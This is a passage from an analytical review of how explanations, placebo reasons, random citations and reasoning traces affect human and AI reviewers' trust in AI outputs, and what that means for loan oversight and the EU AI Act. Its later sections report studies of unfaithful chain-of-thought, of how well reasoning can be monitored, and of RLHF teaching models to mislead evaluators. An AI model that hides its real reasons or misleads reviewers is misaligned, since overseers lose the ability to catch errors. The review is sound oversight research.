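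Sharma and colleagues say they only assumed that the ordinary explanations were faithful. Since a headline has no right answer, the experiment also can't show whether false explanations lead to more mistakes. But it does suggest that studies in which people compare explanations side by side may overestimate how well people will recognise a poor explanation at work.

### Longer and more confident explanations

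Extra words can also raise people's confidence in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read a language model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was correct. The study used multiple-choice exam questions and short trivia questions, chosen so that the models' confidence would often be low. The three models got between 50% and 63% of them right.

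In part of the study, the researchers produced nine versions of the explanations, combining three lengths with three levels of expressed confidence. For the multiple-choice questions, they fixed the model's answer before prompting the model to explain it, so a longer explanation couldn't improve the answer. People were still more confident in answers with longer explanations.

This resembles a presence effect, because people gave credit for the amount of explanation. But the longer versions may have contained more facts and arguments, some of them true. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to add sentences that contain no information about the answer.

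In the exam study, too, length could explain some of the difference between conditions. Palod and colleagues limited the summaries and one-sided explanations to about 250 words, while the trace they publish as an example is several times longer.

Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in language models' answers to multiple-choice questions with the models' own confidence, measured as the probability a model gave the option it picked. People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. The models' probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than people's confidence did, so the explanations left out useful information about which answers were likely to be right.

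The researchers then matched the wording to the probability, so explanations began with an expression of doubt when the probability was low. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Expressions of confidence can evidently be informative when they match the chance of being right, but in an ordinary explanation, a confident tone may reflect only the model's usual style.

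Newer experiments look at the same features in visible reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) shows people an image with a scenario, a model's moral judgment and the reasoning behind it. It varies the tone of the reasoning and whether it contains flaws such as missing steps, contradictions and invented details. This design can show whether people respond to errors in reasoning or mainly to how confident it sounds. *ReTrace* (2025) compares a raw reasoning trace with two interactive diagrams of it, and measures how well people understand the reasoning, how much they trust it and how much effort it takes to read.

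### Random references

Many chatbots add references to their answers. A reference is supposed to show what an answer is based on, so it serves as a kind of explanation. A researcher can easily turn it into a placebo by replacing it with a reference from an unrelated answer.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how references affect people's trust in ChatGPT's answers. Each of the 303 participants typed in ten questions of their own, read answers that the researchers had cut to three sentences, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no references, some saw one and some saw five. The references were either relevant or taken at random from answers to other participants' questions.

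Even the relevant references weren't faithful, because they played no part in producing ChatGPT's answer, though they may have supported it. ChatGPT wrote the answer first, and the researchers then put it into a search engine and used the top results as references.

Average trust was 7.73 without references, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In a regression that adjusted for people's age, education and other characteristics, trust was 0.39 points higher with relevant references than with none, and 0.27 points lower with random references than with relevant ones. Trust was therefore about 0.13 points higher with random references than with none.

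Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that references significantly increased trust even when they were random, but they report no test comparing random references with no references. The 0.13-point gain in trust from random references has a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.1 to 0.3, so chance could easily account for it.

Even that interval is too narrow, because the analysis treats the ten ratings from each person as if they came from ten people. Some people give high ratings to everything. If the correlation between two ratings by the same person were 0.3, for example, the standard errors should be about √(1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 1.9 times as large. The gain from relevant references would still be significant, but the difference between relevant and random ones would not.

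A better reason to believe that references work like a placebo is that people rarely checked where they led. The references appeared as small numbers after the answer, and people could see a web address only by moving the mouse over a number. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with references, or about 10%. For the other 90%, random and relevant references looked the same.

Checking is also unlikely to explain why random references lowered trust by 0.27 points on average. For checked answers to account for the whole difference, trust in them would have had to be nearly three points lower, but checked answers with random references still had an average rating of 7.55. Much of the difference between random and relevant references was probably due to chance.

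The more informative comparison is between people who saw references of any kind and people who saw none. Those who saw references gave ratings about 0.4 points higher, mostly without checking where the references led. This is a small presence effect on reported trust. Part of the difference could come from timing, because answers with references took slightly longer to appear and people may have thought the system was working harder.

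Ding and colleagues found that when people checked a random reference, they trusted the answer no more than one without references (7.55 compared with 7.73, p = .38). Seeing an irrelevant address may have lowered their trust. But people were probably more likely to check answers they already doubted, and in general they gave lower ratings to the answers they checked.

Ding and colleagues found no significant drop in trust after people checked an irrelevant reference from the chatbot, comparing ratings for the three questions before a check with those for the three questions after it. There were few checks to analyse, so the study could have missed a moderate loss of trust. People may also have seen the address without realising that it was irrelevant.

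Kim and colleagues found that clickable sources made people rely more on a language model's right answers and less on its wrong ones, which a placebo couldn't do. People get this benefit only if they look at the sources or at least consider whether they fit the answer. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 114 of the 197 people who received references never checked any.

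## Why reviewers accept explanations without checking them

People rarely checked the chatbot's references, although it would have taken only a moment. There are three main accounts of why people accept explanations so readily. They may not take in the content, decide checking isn't worth the trouble, or have no way to check.

According to the surface-cue account, people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, and hardly consider the content. Langer and colleagues describe a similar script for granting favours. If the surface-cue account is right, placebic explanations should raise acceptance about as much as real ones, whether the AI is right or wrong.

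One account is that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) take this idea from behavioural economics and argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that accepting a wrong answer is often a strategic choice. If so, people should catch more errors when checking is easier or when mistakes have worse consequences for them.

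The verifiability account comes from *In Search of Verifiability*, in which Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person confirm whether the answer is right. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the route, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall. When an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend, it can list the factors behind its prediction, but a judge can't use the list to confirm something that hasn't happened yet. On this account, most explanations won't help people catch errors, even if they faithfully describe how the AI reached its answer.

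### When checking is worth the effort

A reviewer who cares only about the expected result should check an output if

chance of error × chance that checking finds it × loss avoided > cost of checking.

Suppose a loan officer thinks that 10% of an AI system's refusals are wrong. Going through the applicant's file would reveal 80% of the mistakes, each mistake costs $500, and the work takes $30 worth of time. Checking then saves 0.10 × 0.80 × $500 = $40 on average, so it is worth doing. An explanation can change the officer's decision by changing these numbers:

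| | Believed chance of error | Expected saving | Cost of checking | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10% | $40 | $30 | Yes |
| Explanation that sounds competent | 5% | $20 | $30 | No |
| Explanation that also points to the right page of the file | 5% | $20 | $10 | Yes |

When checking costs $30, the officer should skip the check on any case with less than a 7.5% chance of error. When it costs $10, the threshold falls to 2.5%. If the explanation only sounds competent, the true error rate is still 10%, so an officer who skips the check saves $30 of work per case but loses an average of $40 in mistakes.

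The officer may also overestimate how many mistakes reading the explanation exposes. Suppose reading it exposes only 10% of mistakes, but the officer believes it exposes 80%. After reading an explanation and finding nothing wrong, the officer will put the remaining chance of error at about 2% and value going through the file at only $9. The real chance is about 9%, so going through the file is worth $36.

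Only the reviewer's own losses matter here, so if the bank pays for mistakes and the officer doesn't, the officer has no financial reason to check. Checking also saves less as AI systems improve. If only 1% of refusals were wrong, checking one would save $4 on average, and a sensible officer would accept nearly all of them unless checking was very quick.

An explanation that the officer recognises as empty shouldn't change any of these numbers. The cost-of-checking account can therefore explain placebo effects only if people also take the presence of an explanation as evidence that the AI is right, which is the main idea of the surface-cue account.

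*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) argues that it can also be rational to stop asking for a better explanation. In its mathematical model, an explainer tries concepts one at a time until the listener knows one. This takes *N*/(*K* + 1) attempts on average if the listener knows *K* of the explainer's *N* concepts. With 100 concepts, it takes 20 attempts if the listener knows 4 of them and 5 attempts if the listener knows 19. Each failure suggests that they share fewer concepts than the listener thought. At some point the listener does better to give up, and may simply trust the explainer.

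### Acceptance of right and wrong advice

Explanations can make people accept more wrong answers even when always agreeing with the AI would lose them a bonus. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran experiments with 1,626 people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions, about as often as people working alone. In the review tasks, people earned an extra bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by always agreeing with the AI.

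One group in each task saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted text (for the reviews) or a short written argument (for the LSAT questions). With beer reviews, people working without the AI were right 82% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer and confidence raised this to 89%, and adding highlights supporting the AI's answer made no significant difference (88%).

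This flat average combines two opposite effects. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, an exception that the paper's abstract leaves out. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and become more careful.

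These results fit the surface-cue account, but they don't rule out other accounts, because nobody saw a placebic explanation. The LSAT arguments in particular could have persuaded people through their content. One of the researchers wrote an argument for every wrong option, in the same style as the arguments for the right ones, so people read a misleading explanation whenever the AI was wrong.

People's descriptions of how they worked better fit the view that they skip checking because of the effort it takes. Bansal and colleagues analysed a sample of these descriptions. Of the 138 people who mentioned using the explanations, only 17 had used them to check the AI. The share was 17% for the reviews, where people could compare a highlight with the surrounding text, and 2% for the LSAT questions, where checking an argument takes about as much thought as answering the question.

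### Mazes that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues directly tested whether people accept AI explanations because checking them takes effort, in five studies with 731 people. Participants saw a maze with four exits and had to find the one connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

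The first study used easy mazes (10 × 10 squares), medium ones (25 × 25) and hard ones (50 × 50). The second added a group who got the route as written directions ("left, left, up, right, down") beside the maze. These directions contain the same information as the line but take much more work to use. In the fourth study, people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer.

The table gives the odds of accepting a wrong answer in the first condition divided by the odds in the second. These ratios are correct only if the published estimates are log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. For example, the odds ratio would be 5.7 if 50% of people accepted a wrong answer without the line and 15% accepted it with the line.

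| Comparison | Maze | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation vs highlighted line | Easy | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| No explanation vs highlighted line | Medium | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| No explanation vs highlighted line | Hard | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Written directions vs highlighted line | Medium | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16.1 |
| Written directions vs highlighted line | Hard | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |
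| 1-cent vs 50-cent bonus | Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

An explanation clearly reduced overreliance in hard mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues also conclude that it made no difference in easy mazes, but the interval is far too wide to show that. These comparisons also don't establish that the explanation helped more in hard mazes than in medium ones, since the two intervals overlap a great deal.

The most interesting result for the three accounts is that people who got written directions accepted wrong answers about as often as people who got no explanation, even though the directions contained everything needed to catch the error. Having the information wasn't enough when using it was hard work. However, the researchers recruited the written-directions group later, so people weren't randomly assigned to get directions or the line, which weakens the comparison between them.

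In a small exploratory study, the researchers made errors in hard mazes obvious by turning the line blue after it went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw these lines accepted a wrong answer. But each person saw only about three wrong answers, and the blue line worked as a warning that the AI had made a mistake, whereas a real system that could detect its own errors this reliably could correct them.

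The bonus study supports the idea that people check more when mistakes cost them more, but money can't be the whole reason. The basic pay was $4 for 20 minutes, or a third of a cent per second. With a 20% chance of error and a 50-cent bonus, a perfect check is worth 10 cents, the pay for 30 seconds of work. With a 1-cent bonus, it is worth less than a second's pay. The people who saw blue lines had no bonus and still rejected every wrong answer. Some participants said they enjoyed the mazes, and most people probably like to be right.

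The fifth study measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. People chose between doing a maze without an explanation for 100 credits and doing it with one for less. After each choice, the researchers adjusted the lower reward to find the amount at which the person had no preference. People gave up about 19 more credits for the highlighted line than for written directions, and about 17 more for the line in a medium maze than in an easy one.

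The maze studies are weaker evidence against the surface-cue account, because Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to remove anything that might affect trust. They gave the AI no name, called its answers "suggestions" and didn't mention its accuracy. They also didn't test placebic explanations. A more impressive system might still have got people to accept wrong answers just by offering a reason.

### Answers that are hard to check

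Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, studied the opposite situation, where people could hardly check the answers. They gave 162 people a short list of measurements and asked them to predict whether a patient had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day or whether water was safe to drink. People made a prediction, saw one from a system called SAL3, and could then change their own. SAL3 guessed at random, and the researchers picked cases so that it was right in exactly half of them.

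Half the participants also saw explanations, which the researchers built after SAL3 had made its predictions. In one, participants read that SAL3 predicted a low risk of stroke because 86.36% of people with similar values were also at low risk. The figure came from real data, but SAL3 hadn't used it, and the explanation didn't show how few people the comparison might include. For a forecast of rain, another explanation listed three of the day's measurements, with the claim that SAL3 would have predicted no rain if they had been different. This explanation is close to placebic because participants could already see the measurements.

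When SAL3 disagreed with them, people who were given explanations had 2.18 times the odds of switching to its answer compared with people who weren't (95% interval 1.04 to 4.56). They were also more confident in their final answers and more likely to agree that they trusted the system. Among people who were not at all confident in their first answer, about 87% switched with an explanation and 71% without. Among the most confident, the figures were 14% and 10%. The researchers had expected explanations to have a larger effect on unsure people, but found no significant evidence of this.

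All three accounts can explain these results. People may have reacted to the mere presence of a reason, or decided that they couldn't check the prediction anyway. Some may have found the content convincing, since 86% of similar patients would normally be a good reason to expect a low risk. Sadeghi and colleagues didn't include a placebic arm, and their analysis doesn't separate switches to right answers from switches to wrong ones.

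An explanation can also increase reliance without increasing reported trust. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated how well six job applicants suited a position, from 0 to 100%. They saw each applicant's CV and a score from an AI system, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as English skills and final grade, had affected the score.

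People noticed the bad scores. Their own ratings differed from the inaccurate scores by 27 points on average, and from the accurate ones by 15. But people who saw bar charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores, by about a third of a standard deviation, while the charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, and the paper overstates its strength. The paper reports p < .001 for the test of whether the charts' effect depended on accuracy, but the reported F of 7.40 gives a p-value of about .007.

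The bar charts contained clues that the scores were wrong. For one applicant, the chart showed final grade and English skills as weaknesses, although the CV on the same page listed an above-average grade and fluent English. Hunsicker and colleagues had expected such contradictions to make people more surprised by bad scores, but found no sign of this. People who saw charts felt they understood the system better (3.04 out of 5, versus 2.58), but they didn't trust it more or think it more competent.

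This doesn't fit the simplest surface-cue account well, because if people took the explanation as a sign of competence, it should have made the system seem more competent. It fits better with the idea that people mistake the explanation for a check, as in the example of the overconfident loan officer. However, the bars also showed specific reasons for a low score, which may have persuaded some people.

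Professionals may not gain much from explanations either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a saliency map added. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The second increase, about seven readings out of 875, wasn't significant. These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they could hide opposite effects like those Bansal and colleagues found.

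### What makes an explanation verifiable

Fok and Weld looked for a pattern in 29 comparisons from earlier studies. They asked whether each explanation let people verify the answer, and whether people with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Doing better than both is a higher standard than reducing overreliance.

| | Comparisons | People and AI together beat both alone |
|---|---|---|
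| Explanation allows verification | 5 | 5 |
| Explanation doesn't allow verification | 24 | 3, but they did so without explanations too |

The pattern has no exceptions, which is a reason for some caution. Fok and Weld could already see the published studies' results when they classified the explanations, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of judgment. One of the five successes is a quiz study by Feng and Boyd-Graber, which Bansal and colleagues, a team that included both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed among the experiments where people and AI together did not outperform both people alone and the AI alone.

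The underlying argument is stronger than the count. Many problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match may take a very long time, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border. If an explanation makes an AI's answer easy to check, even a bad AI can help. Fok and Weld imagine an image-labelling AI that is right only 10% of the time, with explanations that always show whether it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would accept the AI's correct labels and label the rest themselves, reaching 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

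An explanation can be true and still leave the answer unverified. Suppose an AI is asked to find the nearest of three exits from a maze and draws a path to one of them. The path shows that this exit is reachable, but not that it is the nearest. To verify that, a person would need to see the shortest path to each exit. Most AI explanations also give too little information to verify the answer. For example, a loan officer can confirm that an applicant's debts take up 45% of her income and still not know whether she would repay the loan.

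This is also why Fok and Weld think faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. A highlighted sentence from a reliable encyclopedia can confirm where Albert Einstein was born, even if the AI got its answer some other way. But highlighted words in a film review may faithfully show why an AI called the review positive, and the reader may still miss the last sentence, which says the film was terrible.

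### Which account fits best

The account based on the effort of checking fits the most results, provided that it includes parts of the other two accounts. Surface cues can make people think an error is less likely, while verifiable explanations make checking easier or more likely to find a mistake. Placebo effects should then appear when people are unsure and checking is difficult, as with random highlights on hotel reviews. Explanations should help when an error is easy to see, as with a line through a wall.

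The surface-cue account alone can't explain why the highlighted line worked and the written directions didn't, or why boxes over wallpaper made people expect more mistakes from an image classifier. The verifiability account explains when explanations help, but not why unverifiable ones so often raise acceptance when people could just ignore them.

But the effort-of-checking account also fits the results well because it is so flexible. Researchers rarely measure how likely people think an error is or how much effort checking takes, so they can choose values afterwards that match almost any result. For instance, Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed in Bansal and colleagues' experiments because the reviews were too easy to judge without help and the LSAT arguments were too hard to follow. That may be true, but nobody measured the effort involved in either case.

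A better experiment would set the price of checking in advance. Researchers could show people an AI's answer to a maze, tell them the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and pay them 50 cents for each correct answer. The walls would be hidden, but people could pay 2 or 8 cents to see the true route. Either price is worth paying, because seeing the route is worth 10 cents on average.

Some people would see only the answer, and others would also see a placebic sentence, such as "The AI chose this exit because it leads out of the maze." If the sentence halved the believed chance of error, seeing the route would seem to be worth 5 cents, so people should still pay 2 cents but not 8. A third group would see the walls and the AI's highlighted line for free. The accounts lead to these predictions:

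| | Placebo, 2-cent fee | Placebo, 8-cent fee | Visible walls and highlighted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface cue | Fewer people check | Fewer people check | People accept as many wrong answers as with a placebo |
| Cost of checking | Little change | Fewer people check | People accept far fewer wrong answers |
| Verifiability | No prediction | No prediction | People accept far fewer wrong answers |

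Before people decide whether to pay to check, the researchers should also ask them how likely the AI is to be wrong. If the placebo made people check less without changing their estimates, the cost-of-checking account would not fully explain its effect.

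## Consequences for oversight that relies on a model's own reasons

One way to oversee an AI system is to have a person approve its outputs after reading the model's own reasons for them. At a bank that uses a language model to process loan applications, this might work as follows:

1. The model reads an applicant's file and recommends granting or refusing the loan.
2. It writes a rationale, such as "Refuse, because her existing debts take up 45% of her income." Some systems show a reasoning trace or a summary of one instead.
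3. A loan officer reads the recommendation and the rationale, and can open the file to check them.
4. The officer approves the recommendation, rejects it or corrects it.
5. The bank acts on the result.

The officer may never find out about some mistakes. If the bank wrongly refuses an applicant, nobody learns that she would have repaid the loan. The officer can therefore read thousands of rationales without learning which kinds to distrust.

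### When a rationale helps

A rationale can help the officer catch mistakes only if convincing rationales are more common for right outputs than for wrong ones. The likelihood ratio measures how much more common they are:

likelihood ratio = P(convincing | output right) ÷ P(convincing | output wrong).

After the officer reads a convincing rationale, the odds that the output is right equal the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. A placebic rationale has a ratio of 1, so it should leave the officer's opinion unchanged.

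Approvals have a likelihood ratio too. Suppose the model makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, so the odds that any one is right are 9 to 1. Working from the files alone, the officer approves 90% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. The bank then adds rationales, and the officer starts approving any recommendation whose rationale is convincing, which in this invented case includes 95% of the right ones and 75% of the wrong ones.

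| | Files only | Rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations approved (of 90) | 81 | 85.5 |
| Wrong recommendations approved (of 10) | 5 | 7.5 |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 1.8 | 1.27 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 5.8% | 8.1% |

The rationales contain some information, since their ratio is above 1 and the approved recommendations are wrong less often than the 10% rate for unreviewed ones. But they contain less information than the files, so oversight gets weaker when the officer reads them instead of checking the files. Using both would improve oversight. If the officer approved only recommendations that passed both tests, 4.6% of the approvals would be wrong, assuming the two tests make independent mistakes.

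The officer may also feel surer than before, if she overestimates how much a convincing rationale tells her.

The bank might still prefer the second arrangement, because the officer approves 4.5 more right recommendations, though also 2.5 more wrong ones. This is an improvement only if approving a wrong recommendation does less than 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. When the review is meant to stop serious mistakes, approving a wrong recommendation probably does much more harm than that.

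Few experiments report the data needed to calculate this ratio. In the exam study by Palod and colleagues, it was about 1.1 for answers alone and between 1.3 and 1.4 with explanations or traces, though with wide margins of error.

### Do models give their real reasons?

A faithful rationale would let the officer see when the model had used a bad reason, such as the applicant's postcode. Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a cue that changes a model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it.

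In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample multiple-choice questions to which the answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on a new question, but justified it with arguments about the question itself. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and the model could still reach the right answer. In those cases, the answer can't have depended entirely on the written reasoning.

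Anthropic repeated this kind of test on reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace before they answer, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers added hints to questions. When a model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without hints. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

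By late 2026, researchers were also asking how much of its reasoning a model needs to write down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write when they do. Various training advances improve both abilities. OpenAI calls them imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of models. It found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

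### Why unfaithful reasons can still be useful

A reviewer can catch errors as long as something in the text differs between right and wrong outputs. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) takes this view of reasoning traces, treating monitoring as predicting some property of the output from the trace. A trace can support such predictions without accurately describing how the model reached its answer.

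Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, but gives the unfaithful rationale that her debts take up 45% of her income. If the officer checks that figure against her file and finds it is only 20%, the officer has found a mistake. If the figure is right, it is a legitimate reason for concern about the loan, whatever actually caused the refusal.

The officer can't discover in this way that the model refuses nearly everyone from that postcode. For each refusal, the model may cite a true and relevant fact about the applicant's finances, while approving people with the same finances who live elsewhere. Faithfulness therefore matters more for finding a pattern across many decisions than for checking one. *Lie to Me* (2026), which surveys tests of faithfulness, makes the related point that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves key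 factors out of its reasoning.

Traces can also be informative because models need them for difficult work. A model can pick up a hint about a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, but it may be unable to solve a long problem without writing out the steps, and a reviewer can then find mistakes in them. METR, which evaluates AI models, made the case for such traces in a 2025 post, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for a trace). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's traces for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

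This advantage may not last. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) accepts that traces have been highly informative in practice, but warns that nothing guarantees they will remain so. The more a model can work out without writing, the fewer of its mistakes have to appear in the trace. The evidence on monitoring also concerns misbehaviour more than ordinary errors. A plan to cheat on a test is easier to recognise in a trace than a subtle mistake in a tax calculation.

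Training can also lower the likelihood ratio. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model to give answers and arguments that people would approve of. Evaluators with three minutes to judge each answer accepted 41% of the wrong answers before this training and 65% afterwards, although the model had barely improved at the task. The study used small models, now several years old, so the size of the effect may be different today.

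The same pressure could affect reasoning traces even if developers reward only the final answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a model uses some of the same weights to write its trace and its answer, so training the answer to look good may change the trace too.

### Swapped explanations and AI reviewers

The reviewer is often another AI. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), one AI agent typically monitors another by reading its actions and reasoning. So it matters whether explanations sway AI reviewers as well as people.

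Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as judges, with no human participants. A forecasting model predicted a French household's electricity use for each of 60 weeks, and software calculated how much each input, such as the previous week's consumption, had contributed to each forecast. GPT-4o and R1 turned these feature attributions into plain-language explanations of up to 200 words. They then judged the forecasts, with instructions to answer as someone with limited knowledge of statistics.

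In one experiment, the judges chose which of four ranges the forecast's error fell into and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They always saw the forecast, the inputs, the attributions and the forecasting model's usual accuracy. In some cases they also saw that week's explanation, and in others they saw one for a different week. Lukassen and colleagues call the swapped explanations placebic, although they are really sham explanations.

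| | Correct range | Average confidence | GPT-4o's confidence | R1's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 | 4.00 | 3.62 |
| Real explanation | 47.9% | 3.95 | 4.00 | 3.90 |
| Swapped explanation | 45.8% | 3.90 | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy. Real explanations raised confidence compared with no explanation (p = .002), and the increase with swapped explanations fell just short of significance (p = .051). Confidence did not differ significantly between real and swapped explanations (p = .12). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised the judges' confidence.

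The results for each judge don't fit this conclusion well. R1's confidence rose by 0.28 points with real explanations but only 0.09 with swapped ones, so the content seems to have mattered for R1. GPT-4o was no more confident with real explanations than with none, and slightly more confident with swapped ones. The overall averages for real and swapped explanations are close because they combine two judges that behaved differently.

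Even the effect of real explanations on confidence is uncertain. In another of the paper's experiments, which used the same task and data, adding a real explanation raised the judges' average confidence from 3.81 to 3.92, but the difference was not significant (p = .62).

The explanations may also have raised confidence by advising readers to trust the forecasts. Lukassen and colleagues had instructed the models to tell readers how much confidence to place in a forecast. The paper's example ends with "You can reasonably trust the prediction", though that forecast was 15.7% too low. Such advice could raise a judge's confidence even when the explanation was written for another week, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of text alone.

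A second experiment tested whether the judges could tell when not to trust a forecast. The researchers falsified the household's past consumption data, making consumption abnormally low in the cold months and high in the warm ones. They produced new forecasts, attributions and explanations from the false data. The judges had to say whether each forecast was reliable.

| | Normal forecasts accepted | Falsified forecasts accepted | Likelihood ratio | Sensitivity | Criterion |
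|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 95.0% | 70.0% | 1.36 | 1.12 | −1.08 |
| Explanation | 98.3% | 85.0% | 1.16 | 1.09 | −1.58 |

Judges detected 30% of unreliable forecasts without explanations and 15% with them. If 10% of all forecasts were unreliable, explanations would raise the unreliable share of accepted forecasts from 7.6% to 8.8%.

The judges' sensitivity hardly changed, so the explanations don't seem to have made them worse at telling reliable forecasts from unreliable ones. But the judges became more willing to call any forecast reliable, which makes their acceptance weaker evidence that a forecast is reliable. Stricter instructions or a higher threshold for acceptance might therefore reverse much of this effect.

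These explanations accurately described the attributions, including how the forecasting model had used the false figures, but omitted that a house near Paris is unlikely to use so little electricity in January. A faithful explanation can evidently reassure a reviewer about a bad output, just as an unfaithful one can expose a mistake. The experiment had no swapped explanations, so we can't tell whether the judges responded to the content or just to the presence of text.

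Lukassen and colleagues speculate that people might be affected even more than the AI judges, because fluent writing tends to sway people. Their results are better evidence about AI reviewers than about people. But both judges are much older than the leading models of late 2026, and an AI built for monitoring would have different instructions.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include most systems that assess whether people are creditworthy. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their outputs correctly, override those outputs and stop the systems. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the outputs, which the Act calls automation bias. A separate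 article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

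The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but awareness of it is a weak requirement. A loan officer may know that people rely on AI too much and still approve 75% of the wrong recommendations. The Act sets no maximum approval rate for wrong recommendations and doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure it. Article 14 also mentions tools for interpreting outputs, and a provider might offer fluent rationales as such a tool without showing that they help anyone find mistakes.

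### From experiments to trained reviewers

Most of the evidence on how people respond to placebo and sham explanations comes from members of the public who worked for less than an hour and had little at stake. A professional reviewer, such as a loan officer, knows the subject, does the job for years and may have to answer for mistakes. There are reasons to expect professionals to do better than these participants, and reasons to expect them to do worse.

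Expertise should make an empty or mistaken rationale easier to spot, but it does not always protect people. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations impressed novices but not experts, and an experienced officer would probably notice a rationale that gets the bank's lending rules wrong. However, in a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, image-based explanations did not significantly help hospital clinicians avoid the errors of a deliberately biased AI.

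Long experience could also either improve or weaken oversight. People who review the same model's outputs for months may learn its habits, such as a vague phrase it tends to use when information is missing. But they can learn this only if they find out which outputs were wrong, and loan officers often don't. Without that feedback, approving the outputs may just become routine.

The largest difference between the experiments and real oversight may be how often the AI is wrong. Half the answers were wrong in several of the experiments, and a bank would be unlikely to use a system with that error rate. People tend to miss things that they rarely encounter. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools, and they missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers who almost never see an error probably also catch a smaller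 share of errors than participants in an experiment do, although judging a rationale is a different task from searching an image.

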